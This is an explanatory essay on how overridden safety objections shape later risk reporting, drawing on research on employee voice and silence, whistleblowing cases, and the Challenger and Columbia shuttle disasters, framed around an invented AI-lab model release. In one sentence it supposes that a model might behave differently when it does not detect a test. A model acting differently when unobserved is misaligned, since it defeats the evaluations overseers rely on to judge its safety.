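# How Overruled Safety Objections Affect Later Reporting of AI Model Risks

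## What an overruled safety objection is, and what people can do after one

A safety objection is a stated view, by someone inside an organisation, that a planned decision is unsafe or has not been shown to be safe. An override is a decision by someone with authority to go ahead anyway. Overrides happen wherever some people look for danger and others keep the schedule, including at space agencies, aircraft makers, nuclear regulators and, more recently, AI labs, the companies that build large AI models. The objector and the colleagues who watched learn something from an override about whether speaking up works and what happens to people who do it, and they apply that lesson to the next risk they notice. This later effect is harder to see, and arguments about an override usually focus on whether the objector was right.

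In an invented example, a lab plans to release a new model on a Thursday and holds a meeting about the launch that Monday. An evaluator at the meeting has spent a month testing whether the model can help someone break into computer networks. She ran most of her tests on an earlier version. The final version has had more training, and it scored higher on the two tests she managed to repeat. She asks for two more weeks to repeat the rest. The head of product answers that a competitor is about to ship and that the lab has already given customers a release date. After thinking it over, the executive in charge says the earlier results left plenty of margin and keeps the Thursday release, and the group moves on to pricing.

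A few months later, a junior engineer who said nothing in that meeting notices something odd in the next model's test logs. He has to decide whether to mention it, and to whom.

### How a release decision runs

Labs follow broadly similar steps before releasing a model. Evaluators test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons or network attacks, and for bad behaviour, such as deceiving its users. Some labs also bring in an outside evaluator, such as METR, to test models or examine incidents. Staff then compare the results with the lab's safety framework, its published rules on which model risks it tests for and what must be in place before release. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. An advisory group of senior staff reviews the results and planned safeguards, then makes a recommendation to an executive, often the chief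 executive, who decides whether to release the model. A board committee may review the decision, and at some labs it can delay or reverse it.

The evaluator in the example is at the start of this route, with no power to stop anything, so she can only persuade. She objects that the lab does not yet know how capable the final model is, but she does not allege that anyone has broken a rule. A framework may well leave open whether tests on an earlier version are good enough. An executive can overrule an objection like that in good faith, which also makes it awkward to take to a regulator or a newspaper.

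### Four answers to an objection

The executive overruled the objection and gave a reason. He could instead have accepted it, by granting the two weeks or by granting four days and a repeat of the most worrying tests. He could also have ignored it, leaving the evaluator's memo unanswered and letting the model ship on Thursday. Or he could have overruled it and penalized her for raising it, for instance by leaving her off the list for the next launch meeting. Any such penalty for raising a concern, formal or informal, is a reprisal.

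These answers bear on two different beliefs. Psychological safety is the belief that one will not be punished or humiliated for speaking up. Perceived impact is the belief that speaking up can change what happens, and researchers call its absence futility. An objector who is overruled but given a real reason may largely keep both beliefs, because she knows that someone weighed her point and roughly what evidence would have changed the decision. Getting no answer weakens perceived impact. A reprisal weakens psychological safety and probably perceived impact as well. These effects are inferred from the definitions, not measured, but they explain why one could learn little about a lab from the number of overrides alone. Most evaluators expect some overrides, since they know that an executive who granted every request for two more weeks would never release anything.

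An override is visible if the objector's colleagues see it or hear about it, but they often know less about it than she does. The people in the room heard the executive's reason, while someone who hears about the decision later may learn only that she asked for more time and the company shipped anyway. The same decision can therefore seem like a reasoned override to the objector and an unexplained dismissal to many of her colleagues.

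### What people can do the next time

The evaluator, or the engineer with the odd log, can now object again, perhaps in writing. A written objection that is kept, with its reasons, in the file of the decision it opposes is a recorded dissent. If ordinary discussion has failed, they can go past their immediate boss to a higher level or a formal channel, which is escalation. Whistleblowing means disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger through a protected channel or to someone outside the organisation. They can also leave or say nothing.

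*Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (Hirschman, 1970) supplied the usual vocabulary for such choices. It describes two responses to a firm, organisation or country that has gone wrong: exit, which is leaving without trying to fix it, and voice, which is speaking up to get it fixed. Loyalty, or attachment to the place, makes people more inclined to stay and speak up.

Exit and voice also interfere with each other. Hirschman pointed to Nigeria's railways and to public schools, where the customers who cared most about quality left. Their departure did not improve the service, and it left voice "fatally weakened". He thought the same of organisations that lose their most valuable members. If the same is true of an AI lab, reporting could fall after an override even if nobody who stays has changed their mind, because the people most likely to ask for two more weeks have left.

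Exit and voice can overlap, though. Writing at the end of the 1960s, Hirschman remarked that hippies had withdrawn from American society so conspicuously that their exit came close to voice. A researcher who publicly posts a resignation letter also combines the two. Hirschman also expected people who had sacrificed a lot to join a group, such as immigrants, to put off admitting any doubts, and then to speak unusually forcefully once they could no longer suppress them. It is plausible, but only a guess, that the same holds for staff who fought hard for a job at a selective lab.

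Exit and voice leave little room for employees who stay and keep quiet, and later researchers have studied them much more. These researchers define voice more narrowly, as raising a concern or suggestion at work with someone able to act on it. Silence is deliberately withholding a concern, so an engineer who never noticed the odd log is not silent in this sense. Morrison (2022), in *Employee Voice and Silence*, reviews evidence that voice and silence have different causes, which makes silence more than the absence of voice. She also acknowledges that the field's standard questionnaires on voice do not cover raising misconduct, harassment or fraud, so there is the least research on the cases where silence does the most harm.

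### How a workforce learns to keep quiet

The worry about visible overrides is that they could silence many employees at once. One person's silence may not matter much if others will still speak. In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) gave that name to employees' widespread withholding of information about potential problems. The article is theoretical and proposes a mechanism without new data. In *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter account of the same work, Morrison and Milliken trace the condition to managers who fear bad news, especially from below, and who take agreement as a sign of health. Such managers ask for little criticism and resist what they get. Employees then talk to one another and come to share the view that speaking up is dangerous, useless, or both.

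The shared view can easily be wrong. In one of Morrison and Milliken's examples, an employee voices dissent and soon afterwards fails to get an expected promotion. Colleagues connect the two events, perhaps mistakenly, and the story spreads until everyone believes that the organisation punishes critics. In another, managers ignore a few comments on one policy change, and staff conclude that managers ignore all comments. Both examples begin with something close to a visible override, and neither requires anyone to have intended a reprisal. Morrison and Milliken expect such beliefs to form fastest among people who resemble one another, stay in their jobs and depend on each other's work. Members of safety teams at AI labs tend to resemble one another and depend on each other's work, but many have not stayed in their jobs.

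Some evidence for this kind of learning comes from interviews. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, spoke to 40 full-time employees in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries, all recruited through part-time MBA classes. Of the 40, 34 had at least once felt unable to raise an issue with their bosses although they thought it important. Only about half felt generally comfortable speaking up. The researchers sorted the reasons people gave, and most people gave more than one:

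| Fear or belief behind the silence | Share of the 40 interviewees |
|---|---|
| Getting a label such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| Damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Futility | 25% |
| Retaliation or punishment | 22.5% |
| Harming or embarrassing someone else | 20% |

Futility and retaliation differ by only one person in this small sample, so their ranking means little. The range of reasons people gave is more informative. Firing and blocked promotion, which anti-retaliation rules address, were only part of what held people back. Many worried about smaller losses, such as a colleague no longer sharing information or a reputation for being difficult. Interviewees explained that these losses add up, because someone with a bad label gets less cooperation, then does worse work, and then has a real career problem.

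When asked about their colleagues, 26 of the 34 said that others knew of the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. Some had learned to keep quiet from their own experience, and others from what happened to a colleague. A man in information systems had raised a concern about policies, heard that he was becoming a troublemaker, and turned himself into what he called a "yes man". A woman at a financial services firm kept quiet because she knew that a colleague had already gone to the boss and been flatly refused. "Based on that vicarious experience, I knew that I wouldn't get anywhere," she told the interviewers. She also expected that people would think badly of her if she spoke up.

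That account is still one person's recollection. Milliken and colleagues warn that their interviewees were young and recalling past events, though they suspect that MBA students are more likely to understate their silence than exaggerate it. Pay and incompetent colleagues came up more often than ethics. Of the interviewees, 22.5% felt unable to raise disagreements with company policies or decisions, the item on the list closest to a safety objection. Interviewees say they learn to stay silent when others are refused, but the interviews can't show how often this happens, because nobody counted the refusals after which colleagues kept speaking up.

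### How much psychological safety varies inside one company

Psychological safety varies between teams within a lab. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Amy Edmondson of Harvard (1999) showed how much it can differ between teams with the same employer. She defined it as a shared belief that "the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking" and surveyed 496 people at an office-furniture manufacturer, of whom 427 replied, from 51 teams. They rated statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team" and how often their team engaged in what Edmondson called learning behaviour, which included seeking feedback, asking for help and talking about errors.

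Teams with more psychological safety reported much more learning behaviour, with a correlation of .80. The correlation was .60 when managers outside the team rated the learning behaviour. The lower figure is more trustworthy because people who like their team tend to rate it higher on everything. Psychological safety also varied widely within the company. Three publications teams with similar designs and resources scored 3.9, 5.0 and 5.9. An evaluator may therefore feel safe among other evaluators but unsafe in the launch meeting, and a lab-wide average would not show this difference.

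Edmondson expected people to admit errors if they believed both that the team would not reject them and that it could do something useful with the information. She measured the second belief as team efficacy, the team's confidence in its own ability. Once she controlled for psychological safety, efficacy added nothing detectable to the members' own ratings of learning and only a little to the outside managers' ratings. Efficacy differs from perceived impact, though, because a safety team can be confident in its tests and equally confident that an executive will release the model anyway. The result is therefore not evidence that futility is a minor problem.

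The survey also covered only one company at one point in time, so it cannot show that psychological safety caused the learning. An override would disturb the process by which people take a risk, go unpunished and so feel safer the next time. Edmondson left that process out of her model and named it as the next thing to study.

### What a count of reports can and cannot reveal

Counting the concerns people raise before and after an override cannot by itself show whether the override silenced them. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) shows why. Edmondson compared eight units in two teaching hospitals and expected the better-led ones to make fewer drug errors. Trained investigators looked for errors over six months through daily chart reviews, visits and confidential reports. They detected between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, and the better-led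 units had the higher rates. The correlation between detected errors and staff ratings of the nurse manager's coaching was .74.

Edmondson's explanation was that nurses under good managers were more willing to reveal mistakes, rather than more likely to make them, and two further checks support her. First, the correlation with coaching was .79 for errors that investigators knew of only because someone had volunteered them. For errors that chart review also found, it was .31, which is indistinguishable from zero with only eight units. Second, a researcher who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and his ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit out of place. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient described being made to feel "on trial". Eight units is a tiny sample, and Edmondson said her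 data could not separate the errors people made from the errors that came to light.

The same difficulty applies to any log of concerns at an AI lab. Roughly,

reports = problems × share that staff notice × share of those that they report.

Suppose a lab logs 40 concerns before one release and 20 before the next, and that staff notice every problem. If the first release had 50 problems, staff reported 80% of them. The second release could have had 25 problems with 80% reported, 50 with 40% reported, or 100 with 20% reported. An executive who sees only the number of concerns would see the same improvement in all three cases. Only the last two would involve a chilling effect, which is a fall in willingness to speak up because people perceive that the organisation suppresses, discourages or punishes concerns.

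A rise in reports is no easier to interpret. It may mean that there is more danger, that staff have more trust, or that staff who used to settle things in conversation now put everything in writing because conversation stopped working. To tell these apart, someone has to look for problems without relying on people to speak up, as the hospital investigators did when they read the charts themselves. At a lab, an outside evaluator could run its own tests, or someone could later search old test logs for warnings that staff saw and never passed on.

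## Studies of employees who were turned down and of colleagues who watched

Some researchers study refusals directly instead of counting reports. They ask people to recall a time when a boss turned down a suggestion, or they stage refusals in an experiment and see who speaks up again. Others question colleagues who saw a refusal.

Hardly any of these studies concern safety objections. Participants mostly propose improvements or complain about pay and workload, and researchers often record what people intend to do rather than what they do. The smaller body of research on safety deals more with hazards to workers than with dangerous products. *See something, say something*, by Tedone, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, pooled 49 studies of employees speaking up about workplace safety. An evaluator who wants two more weeks of tests has more at stake than a student with an idea for an advertisement.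 She could be harder to discourage because the danger is serious, or easier because she would be delaying a launch.

### After the boss says no

The executive in the invented launch meeting gave the evaluator a reason. In *Voice resilience*, King, Ryan and Van Dyne (2019) studied the effects of such explanations. They distinguish between how specific an explanation is (how much factual detail it contains) and how sensitive it is (how considerately the boss treats the person who spoke up).

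Rice University's *How bosses react influences whether workers speak up* (2019) describes two studies. In one, 197 people wrote about a time when a supervisor rejected their suggestion. They then answered questions about the supervisor's explanation, how the episode made them feel and how likely they were to speak up in future. In the other, 223 students played interns at a marketing firm that was developing advertisements. Students who made a suggestion got one of four refusals, ranging from sensitive and well explained to insensitive and poorly explained. They then had a second chance to make suggestions, on different material.

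In both studies, sensitivity predicted how safe people felt speaking up and whether they would do it again, but specificity did not. This counts against the idea that a detailed reason keeps an objector going because it tells her what evidence would have changed the decision. Detail may still matter more to an evaluator than to an intern. An evaluator who learns which test result reassured the executive knows what to measure next time, whereas an intern who learns why a slogan failed can't do much with the information. The experiment also split 223 students among four replies, so it could have missed a modest effect. In the recall survey, people who had given up on a boss may have remembered him as ruder than he was.

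King also advises that leaders who can't give their full reasons because of strategy or confidentiality should considerately explain why. Executives at AI labs will often be in that position.

Every student in the marketing experiment was refused, so King and colleagues could compare refusals with one another but could not measure the effect of being refused rather than accepted. Andrieu, Milhabet and colleagues (2024), in *Voice in the Void*, ran two online experiments in which some participants had their ideas accepted. They told 339 university students that they were collecting ideas for improving student life, on four topics such as exam conditions and the welcome for new students. After each topic, one group read that the experimenters had kept their proposals, another read that the experimenters had not, and a third read only that it was time for the next topic. The researchers assigned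 students to these groups at random. After four rounds, everyone could choose whether to comment on a fifth topic.

Students who had been refused four times were more likely to decline. The researchers measured the link between group and choice with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no link to 1 for a perfect one. It was .23 for the students and .16 when the researchers repeated the experiment with 315 American retail workers and questions about their jobs. Both effects are fairly small, but the refused groups felt much more helpless. On a five-point scale of helplessness, refused students scored 3.88, against 2.73 for students whose proposals the experimenters kept. Among the retail workers, the scores were 3.57 and 2.29.

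Refusals did not reduce the number of proposals that retail workers wrote during the four compulsory rounds. Andrieu and colleagues suspect that these participants, who earned £1.60 each, kept writing because they thought their payment depended on it. The difference appeared only once speaking up became optional. Similarly, evaluators at a lab could keep completing every required test report but stop mentioning odd results that no form covers, and the paperwork would look as full as before.

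Many of the students left. Of the 420 who started in the refused group, 86 remained in the final sample, compared with 133 of 404 in the accepted group. This fits Hirschman's concept of exit. The .23 probably understates the effect, since the most discouraged students had left before they could turn down the fifth topic.

The oddest result came from the people who never got a verdict. In both experiments, they were the least inclined to decline the extra topic, and they rated their influence almost as highly as those who were repeatedly told yes. They seem to have taken the lack of an answer as a good sign. An evaluator whose memo gets no answer may do the same at first, but presumably not after the model ships.

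The procedure took about 15 minutes, and the refusals came from strangers without explanation. It resembles a series of curt dismissals more than a considered decision to overrule an objection, and how long the effect lasts is unknown.

Refusals in real organisations are often less final. In *The Voice Cultivation Process*, Satterstrom, Kerrissey and DiBenigno followed a healthcare team for 31 months and recorded 208 ideas that members raised with people who had more authority. Most were rejected on the spot, but 49 ideas that had seemed dead were later put into practice with help from teammates. Someone who has seen that happen has reason not to treat a refusal as final. Refusals before a model release are harder to reverse, because a request for two more weeks of testing is pointless once the model is out, although the tests might become standard for the next release.

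Refusal might even improve employees' later suggestions. Liu (2022) proposes in *More efforts after feeling rejected* that employees who conclude from a refusal that their suggestion was poor may become more motivated to make a good one. If so, the evaluator might return with better evidence instead of raising fewer objections. This seems most likely when she thinks the executive had a good reason to refuse.

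### Why people stop

Having an objection refused could discourage people from raising another, either because they expect to achieve nothing or because they expect to suffer for it. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, argue that these beliefs drive different behaviour. In a meta-analysis, they found a correlation of −.15 between voice and silence. If silence were just the absence of voice, the correlation would be close to −1. How often an evaluator speaks up is therefore almost no guide to how much she withholds.

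On any single issue a person either speaks up or doesn't, but over many issues one person can both raise and withhold more concerns than another. Suppose that over a year one evaluator notices ten problems, raises six and keeps quiet about four, while her colleague notices two and raises both. A manager who sees six reports from her and two from him might well worry more about him.

According to Psych Safety's *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, an online digest of the article, the meta-analysis covered 162 papers, with more than 50,000 respondents on voice but only about 12,500 on silence. Perceived impact accounted for 67% of the variation in voice that the predictors explained, and psychological safety for 28%. For silence the order reversed, with psychological safety at 85% and perceived impact at 11%. These percentages don't measure how much of the total variation the predictors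 explained, and many other things also affect whether people speak up.

Sherf and colleagues explain the pattern with a theory from personality research, in which one mental system moves people towards rewards and a separate one holds them back from threats. The first leads people to speak up when they see something to gain, and the second keeps them silent when they see something to fear. They group warnings about risk, which include safety objections, with other forms of speaking up. Although a warning is meant to prevent harm, the person who gives it is taking a risk to achieve something. Psych Safety reports that the study's data support this grouping.

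Their second study surveyed people repeatedly over six months, so unlike Edmondson's one-off survey, it could test which changes came first. Perceived impact and psychological safety predicted later voice and silence, but voice and silence did not predict later changes in those beliefs. This timing supports the proposed direction of cause, although people rated their own behaviour. The results also hint that speaking up does little by itself to change those beliefs. The response people get may matter more, but the study did not test this.

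*When is silence golden* (2022), a separate meta-analysis of 168 samples and 63,134 employees, also found that the causes shared by voice and silence affect the two to different degrees. The general idea therefore doesn't depend on one research team.

If the two-cause account applies to a lab, an override would mainly reduce how much people volunteer, by weakening their sense that speaking up makes a difference, while a reprisal would mainly increase how much they deliberately hold back. This is an inference from the correlations, and the division is probably less clean, since someone who keeps quiet because objecting is futile is also withholding a concern. Researchers call this acquiescent silence. Andrieu and colleagues argue that fear doesn't explain it and that repeated failure is enough to suppress the drive to speak.

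In the marketing experiment, feeling safe brought people back after a refusal. This seems to conflict with Sherf's results, but King and colleagues refused every student, so perceived impact had less room to vary, leaving safety to explain more of the difference in who came back. Both findings could hold in the same AI lab, where a considerate refusal would protect people's sense of safety but do little to persuade them that objecting works.

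Withholding concerns also harms the employees who do it. Silence accounted for 92% of the variation in burnout that voice and silence together explained. If people at a lab respond to overrides by saying less but worrying just as much, some may burn out and leave, and the lab would lose the knowledge they never passed on.

### What colleagues take from it

The junior engineer with the odd log has never objected to anything, so he can judge only from other people's experience. Snoep-Delleman, Akkerman and colleagues (2026), in *If they can do it, so can I*, studied Dutch workers in much the same position. In 2017 they asked people who had not raised an issue in the previous three years whether they had seen or heard of a colleague doing so, and how the supervisor responded. In late 2018 they asked those who had since had a problem at work whether they had raised it. Of these 829 people, 64%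 said they had.

About 15% of the 829 workers knew of a colleague who had spoken up and met a supportive response, such as a supervisor helping to fix the issue. About 8%, or 70 people, knew of one who had met a suppressive response, such as bullying or threats. The rest knew of no colleague who had spoken up. The 2017 survey also measured whether workers believed their supervisor listens and cares, which is close to perceived impact. It also measured their confidence in their own ability to speak up, which the researchers call voice efficacy.

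The figures below are standardised coefficients, which one can read roughly like correlations.

| Link | Coefficient | Detectable? |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague suppressed → supervisor seems responsive | −.178 | Yes |
| Colleague suppressed → own confidence | .050 | No |
| Colleague supported → supervisor seems responsive | .136 | Yes |
| Colleague supported → own confidence | .147 | Yes |
| Supervisor seems responsive → raises own problem | .047 | No |
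| Own confidence → raises own problem | .164 | Yes |

Workers who knew of a colleague whose concerns had been suppressed thought less of their supervisor, but that opinion was not detectably related to whether they later raised a problem. Snoep-Delleman and colleagues found no evidence that suppression discouraged speaking up. Support was associated with more confidence, and confident workers spoke up more, but multiplying the two associations gives an effect of only about .02.

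This fairly direct test of a chilling effect on onlookers came out negative, but it is weak evidence that no such effect exists. The group was small (70 people), up to four years could pass between what they saw and what they did, and the two questions about the supervisor did not correlate very well. The problems were also mostly personal. Of the 829, 43% had too much work pressure and 33% were unhappy with their wages, while 12% lacked the means to do their job safely. People may push for better pay even from a boss who never listens, because they need the money.

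An evaluator who asks for two more weeks of testing gains nothing for herself, so her objection is closer to a suggestion made for the organisation's benefit. The evidence on such suggestions is different. Snoep-Delleman and colleagues cite several studies, including an earlier one of their own, in which people who expected their supervisor to be responsive spoke up more. The −.178 could therefore matter more at a lab than it did among these workers.

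The comparison by Snoep-Delleman and colleagues also leaves out anything like an ordinary override. They excluded the closest reply, in which the supervisor says he or she can't do much about the issue, and 36 people who knew only of a response that was neither supportive nor suppressive. In a further analysis, they added back these 36 people, along with 15 who had seen both kinds of response. This combined group also saw supervisors as less responsive (−.101), with no detectable loss of confidence. The group is tiny and mixed, but this result is the closest this research comes to measuring how a plain refusal looks to a bystander.

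Seeing a colleague speak up may encourage employees to do the same. Ng, Lucianetti and colleagues (2021), in *You Speak, I Speak*, asked 661 employed adults to imagine a product meeting in which a coworker either made suggestions or stayed silent. Those whose coworker spoke were more confident that they could speak up too (4.21 against 3.88 on a five-point scale) and expected more benefit from doing so (4.12 against 3.81). People who held either belief more strongly also had a stronger intention to speak. In a second experiment, 548 full-time employees recalled a real meeting. The difference in confidence was the same size (4.03 against 3.70), but the difference in expected benefit was smaller (3.21 against 3.10). Ng and colleagues also found support for this effect in a survey of 549 pairs of coworkers in Hong Kong and Italy.

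Expected benefit in these experiments included a better chance of promotion, so it isn't the same as expecting to change a decision. The experiments also varied whether the coworker spoke, not how the boss replied. The engineer in the launch meeting saw a colleague stand up to an executive, which may have emboldened him, and then saw the executive go ahead anyway. Nobody in this research has separated the effect of seeing someone object from the effect of seeing the objection overruled. Some visible overrides may leave onlookers more willing to object than if the evaluator had said nothing.

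Poulton, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *My Manager Endorsed My Coworkers' Voice* that employees who see a manager endorse a colleague's suggestion can react both positively and negatively. At a lab, giving the evaluator her two weeks might encourage other testers but irritate the product staff who had promised customers a date.

### How overrides and penalties add up

An invented calculation shows how these beliefs could combine. Suppose that a person reports a concern if

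p × V > q × C + e,

where p is the chance that reporting changes the decision, V is the value of changing it, q is the chance of a penalty, C is the cost of that penalty and e is the effort of reporting. For one evaluator, V is 100, C is 200, e is 10 and q is 0.05. Managers accepted three of her last five objections, so she puts p at 3/5. The left side comes to 60 and the right side to 20, and she reports.

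Managers then overrule her next four objections. She has now succeeded three times in nine, so p falls to 3/9 and the left side to 33. That is still more than 20, so she keeps reporting, and from outside nothing seems to have changed. Then the lab dismisses a colleague who had objected to a release, and she raises q to 0.15. This doubles the right side to 40, which is more than 33, so she stops reporting.

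The overrides had used up her margin before the dismissal, though a manager looking for the cause would probably blame the dismissal. With her original record, the comparison would have been 60 against 40, and she would have kept reporting.

If each of the four overrides had come with a partial fix, such as a repeat of the most worrying test, she might have counted each as half a success. Then p would be 5/9 and the left side would be 56, so she would report even after the dismissal.

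For a lesser concern, with V at 50, the four overrides are enough on their own, because 17 is less than 20. In fact three would do. How serious a concern must be before she reports it therefore depends on what has happened to her and her colleagues:

| What has happened | p | q × C + e | She reports if V is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three successes in five objections | 3/5 | 20 | 33 |
| Four more overrides | 3/9 | 20 | 60 |
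| Four more overrides, then the dismissal | 3/9 | 40 | 120 |
| The same, but each override brought a partial fix | 5/9 | 40 | 72 |

People stop reporting smaller concerns first, but they often can't tell how serious a concern is when they first notice it. An odd entry in an engineer's log might be a harmless bug or the first sign that the model behaves differently when it doesn't detect a test, and an engineer who guesses that it's harmless won't report it.

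A colleague who watches may also be easier to discourage than the evaluator, because he has no record of his own. Suppose he starts with p at 1/2 and gives this guess the weight of one success and one failure. Watching one override then lowers his p to 1/3, a level the evaluator reached only after four overrides.

Employees don't do this arithmetic in a launch meeting, and different numbers would give different results. The formula also omits how a refusal feels, except perhaps through q, since a considerate refusal makes people feel safer. It also leaves out people who report because they think it is right, even when they expect little to come of it.

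### Taking the concern outside

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, with fraud (23%) and safety violations (20%) the most common kinds of wrongdoing. At least 87% of the whistleblowers apparently acted partly for moral reasons. At least 40% reported despite doubting that anyone would act, and at least 43% reported despite fearing retaliation. Many of these figures are minimums because the public record is often unclear.

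Their fears were reasonable. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43% to 57%.

Of the 30, 15 made their first report inside the organisation and 15 made it outside. At least 25 (83%) made their last report outside, so at least ten of those who began inside later went outside. Beri and Baker cite an earlier study by Vandekerckhove and Phillips that found the same shift towards more independent recipients and did not rely on famous cases.

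The drift fits the formula. An override lowers an employee's estimate of p for reporting to her own managers, but it gives her no reason to think worse of a regulator or a newspaper. If she still cares enough about the concern and can bear the higher risk of a penalty, going outside may start to look better than trying again inside. A lab that assumes the matter is over once internal objections stop could be badly surprised by an outside report.

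These cases don't show how often this happens. Beri and Baker warn that their sample is small, leans towards famous people and includes only those whose reports succeeded. It leaves out people who raised a concern, were turned down and then kept quiet, so it could show a strong shift towards outside reporting even if nearly everyone who was turned down gave up. Half of the whistleblowers also reported outside their organisation first, so their own managers' refusal can't have prompted that, though they may have learned from a colleague who was turned down.

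The cases also differ from most disputes over a model release. At least 90% of the whistleblowers understood the general nature and scope of the wrongdoing, and in 80% of cases it was still going on. An evaluator who thinks the tests were inadequate may not know whether the lab has violated any rule. Beri and Baker expect this difficulty with AI rules and suggest that a whistleblower office include advisers who can help people judge whether they have reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred.

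## Challenger and Columbia: a reversed launch objection and an unsent email

NASA lost two space shuttles, each with a crew of seven. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003. Before each loss, engineers raised a concern, managers rejected it, and most of the engineers then stopped pressing it. Investigators collected enough testimony, emails and logs to trace these refusals almost hour by hour. Each case shows fairly clearly how people behave in the hours and days after they are overruled. There is only weak evidence that Columbia's engineers stopped pressing because Challenger had taught NASA's engineers that objecting was useless.

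### The evening before the Challenger launch

Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed them. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between booster segments against hot gas. The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed after the accident, traced the loss of Challenger to a failed seal in one joint of the right booster.

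Thiokol's engineers already distrusted that joint. After a launch in January 1985 with the O-rings at about 53°F, they found jet-black grease behind the first ring, which meant hot gas had got past it. In a memo quoted by the Online Ethics Center, Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, warned his managers that without immediate action "we stand in jeopardy of losing a flight".

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time the next morning. That evening, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida joined a conference call. Thiokol's engineers explained that cold makes the rubber O-rings harder and slower to seal. Boisjoly compared using cold rubber to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. If the first ring sealed late, the second might not seal at all. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below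 53°F, the coldest they had been in flight.

NASA's managers first challenged the evidence. They pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a launch at 75°F, so temperature did not obviously explain the damage. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had left far more soot, but he couldn't quantify his concern when asked because he lacked the test data, which he had been trying to get since October. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that the rule might keep the shuttle from flying until April. His colleague George Hardy said he was "appalled" but would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

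Thiokol's managers asked to leave the call for five minutes and stayed off for about thirty. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Rogers Commission that NASA had asked for a reassessment, while Mulloy denied directing one. In Utah, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw they were not persuading the managers. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend launching. They reasoned that the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the second would seal if the first did not.

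Lund later told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to prove that it was ready to fly. That night his team ended up trying to prove that the motor would fail, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out how strange this standard was. If Boisjoly had proved that every seal would fail, he would have been wrong, because five of them held. An objector who has to prove that disaster is certain will almost always lose, even when the danger is real.

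### Who went quiet, and what happened to them

At about 11 p.m., Thiokol's Joseph Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody answered. McDonald also stayed silent, though he had argued to Mulloy and Reinartz against launching during the break and argued against it again after the call. He had spoken only once on the open line, before the break, when he said that the second ring was in a good position to seal. Hardy took this as support for launching.

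Boisjoly had concluded that "there was no point in me doing anything any further". He also told the Commission that managers are entitled to hear an engineer out and then decide otherwise. Robert Ebeling, who had called the engineers together that afternoon, did not confront the managers that night. According to the Online Ethics Center, he said on television ten years later that he should have done more.

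Mulloy then phoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, at about 11:30 p.m. to discuss rough seas around the booster recovery ships, but did not mention the O-rings. He considered the matter settled at his own level. Aldrich and three other senior officials, including the launch director, told the Rogers Commission that they had never heard of Thiokol's objection. Thiokol's managers had overruled their own engineers and now recommended launching, so NASA had not formally overridden anyone, and the officials above Mulloy had no objection to weigh.

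McDonald and Boisjoly testified about the call in February 1986. Thiokol then removed McDonald from his post and stopped Boisjoly from dealing with NASA, which both men saw as punishment. After protests from commissioners and members of Congress, the company put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint. Boisjoly went on leave that summer and never returned to his job. Colleagues therefore saw the company penalise two men for telling investigators what had happened, and then outside pressure help one of them. Nobody measured how this affected later reporting at Thiokol.

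### Three requests for pictures of Columbia's wing

About 82 seconds into Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day but could not tell how much damage it had done. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes three attempts to have the Defense Department photograph the wing in orbit. Bob Page, who chaired the group that analysed launch film, asked on 17 January, and Bob White, a manager at a contractor, asked on 21 January. Later that day, Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who co-chaired the team assessing the damage, emailed his own engineering managers: "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

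Two managers who had heard the first two requests approached the Defense Department without clearing it with Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team. On 22 January, Ham asked several people, but not Rocha's team, whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and they said no. NASA cancelled its request within 90 minutes of making it. According to notes the Board obtained, Ham reasoned that even if the pictures showed damage, nobody could do anything about it. In a later study for the Board, NASA judged that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been challenging but feasible if managers had learned of the damage within the first week.

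Wald and Schwartz (2003) reported in *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication* that Ham did not know about the three requests. The Board acknowledged that she said she was unaware of what the team wanted, but noted that she never asked the team's members.

The cancellation was partly an answer to the earlier request from Page's group, but Rocha's team took it as a final refusal of its own request. Team members also heard that they needed to show a "mandatory need" for pictures. When the Board later asked what that meant, most of them shrugged. They had to show that the damage was bad before they could get the pictures they wanted for assessing it. Thiokol's engineers had faced much the same demand in 1986.

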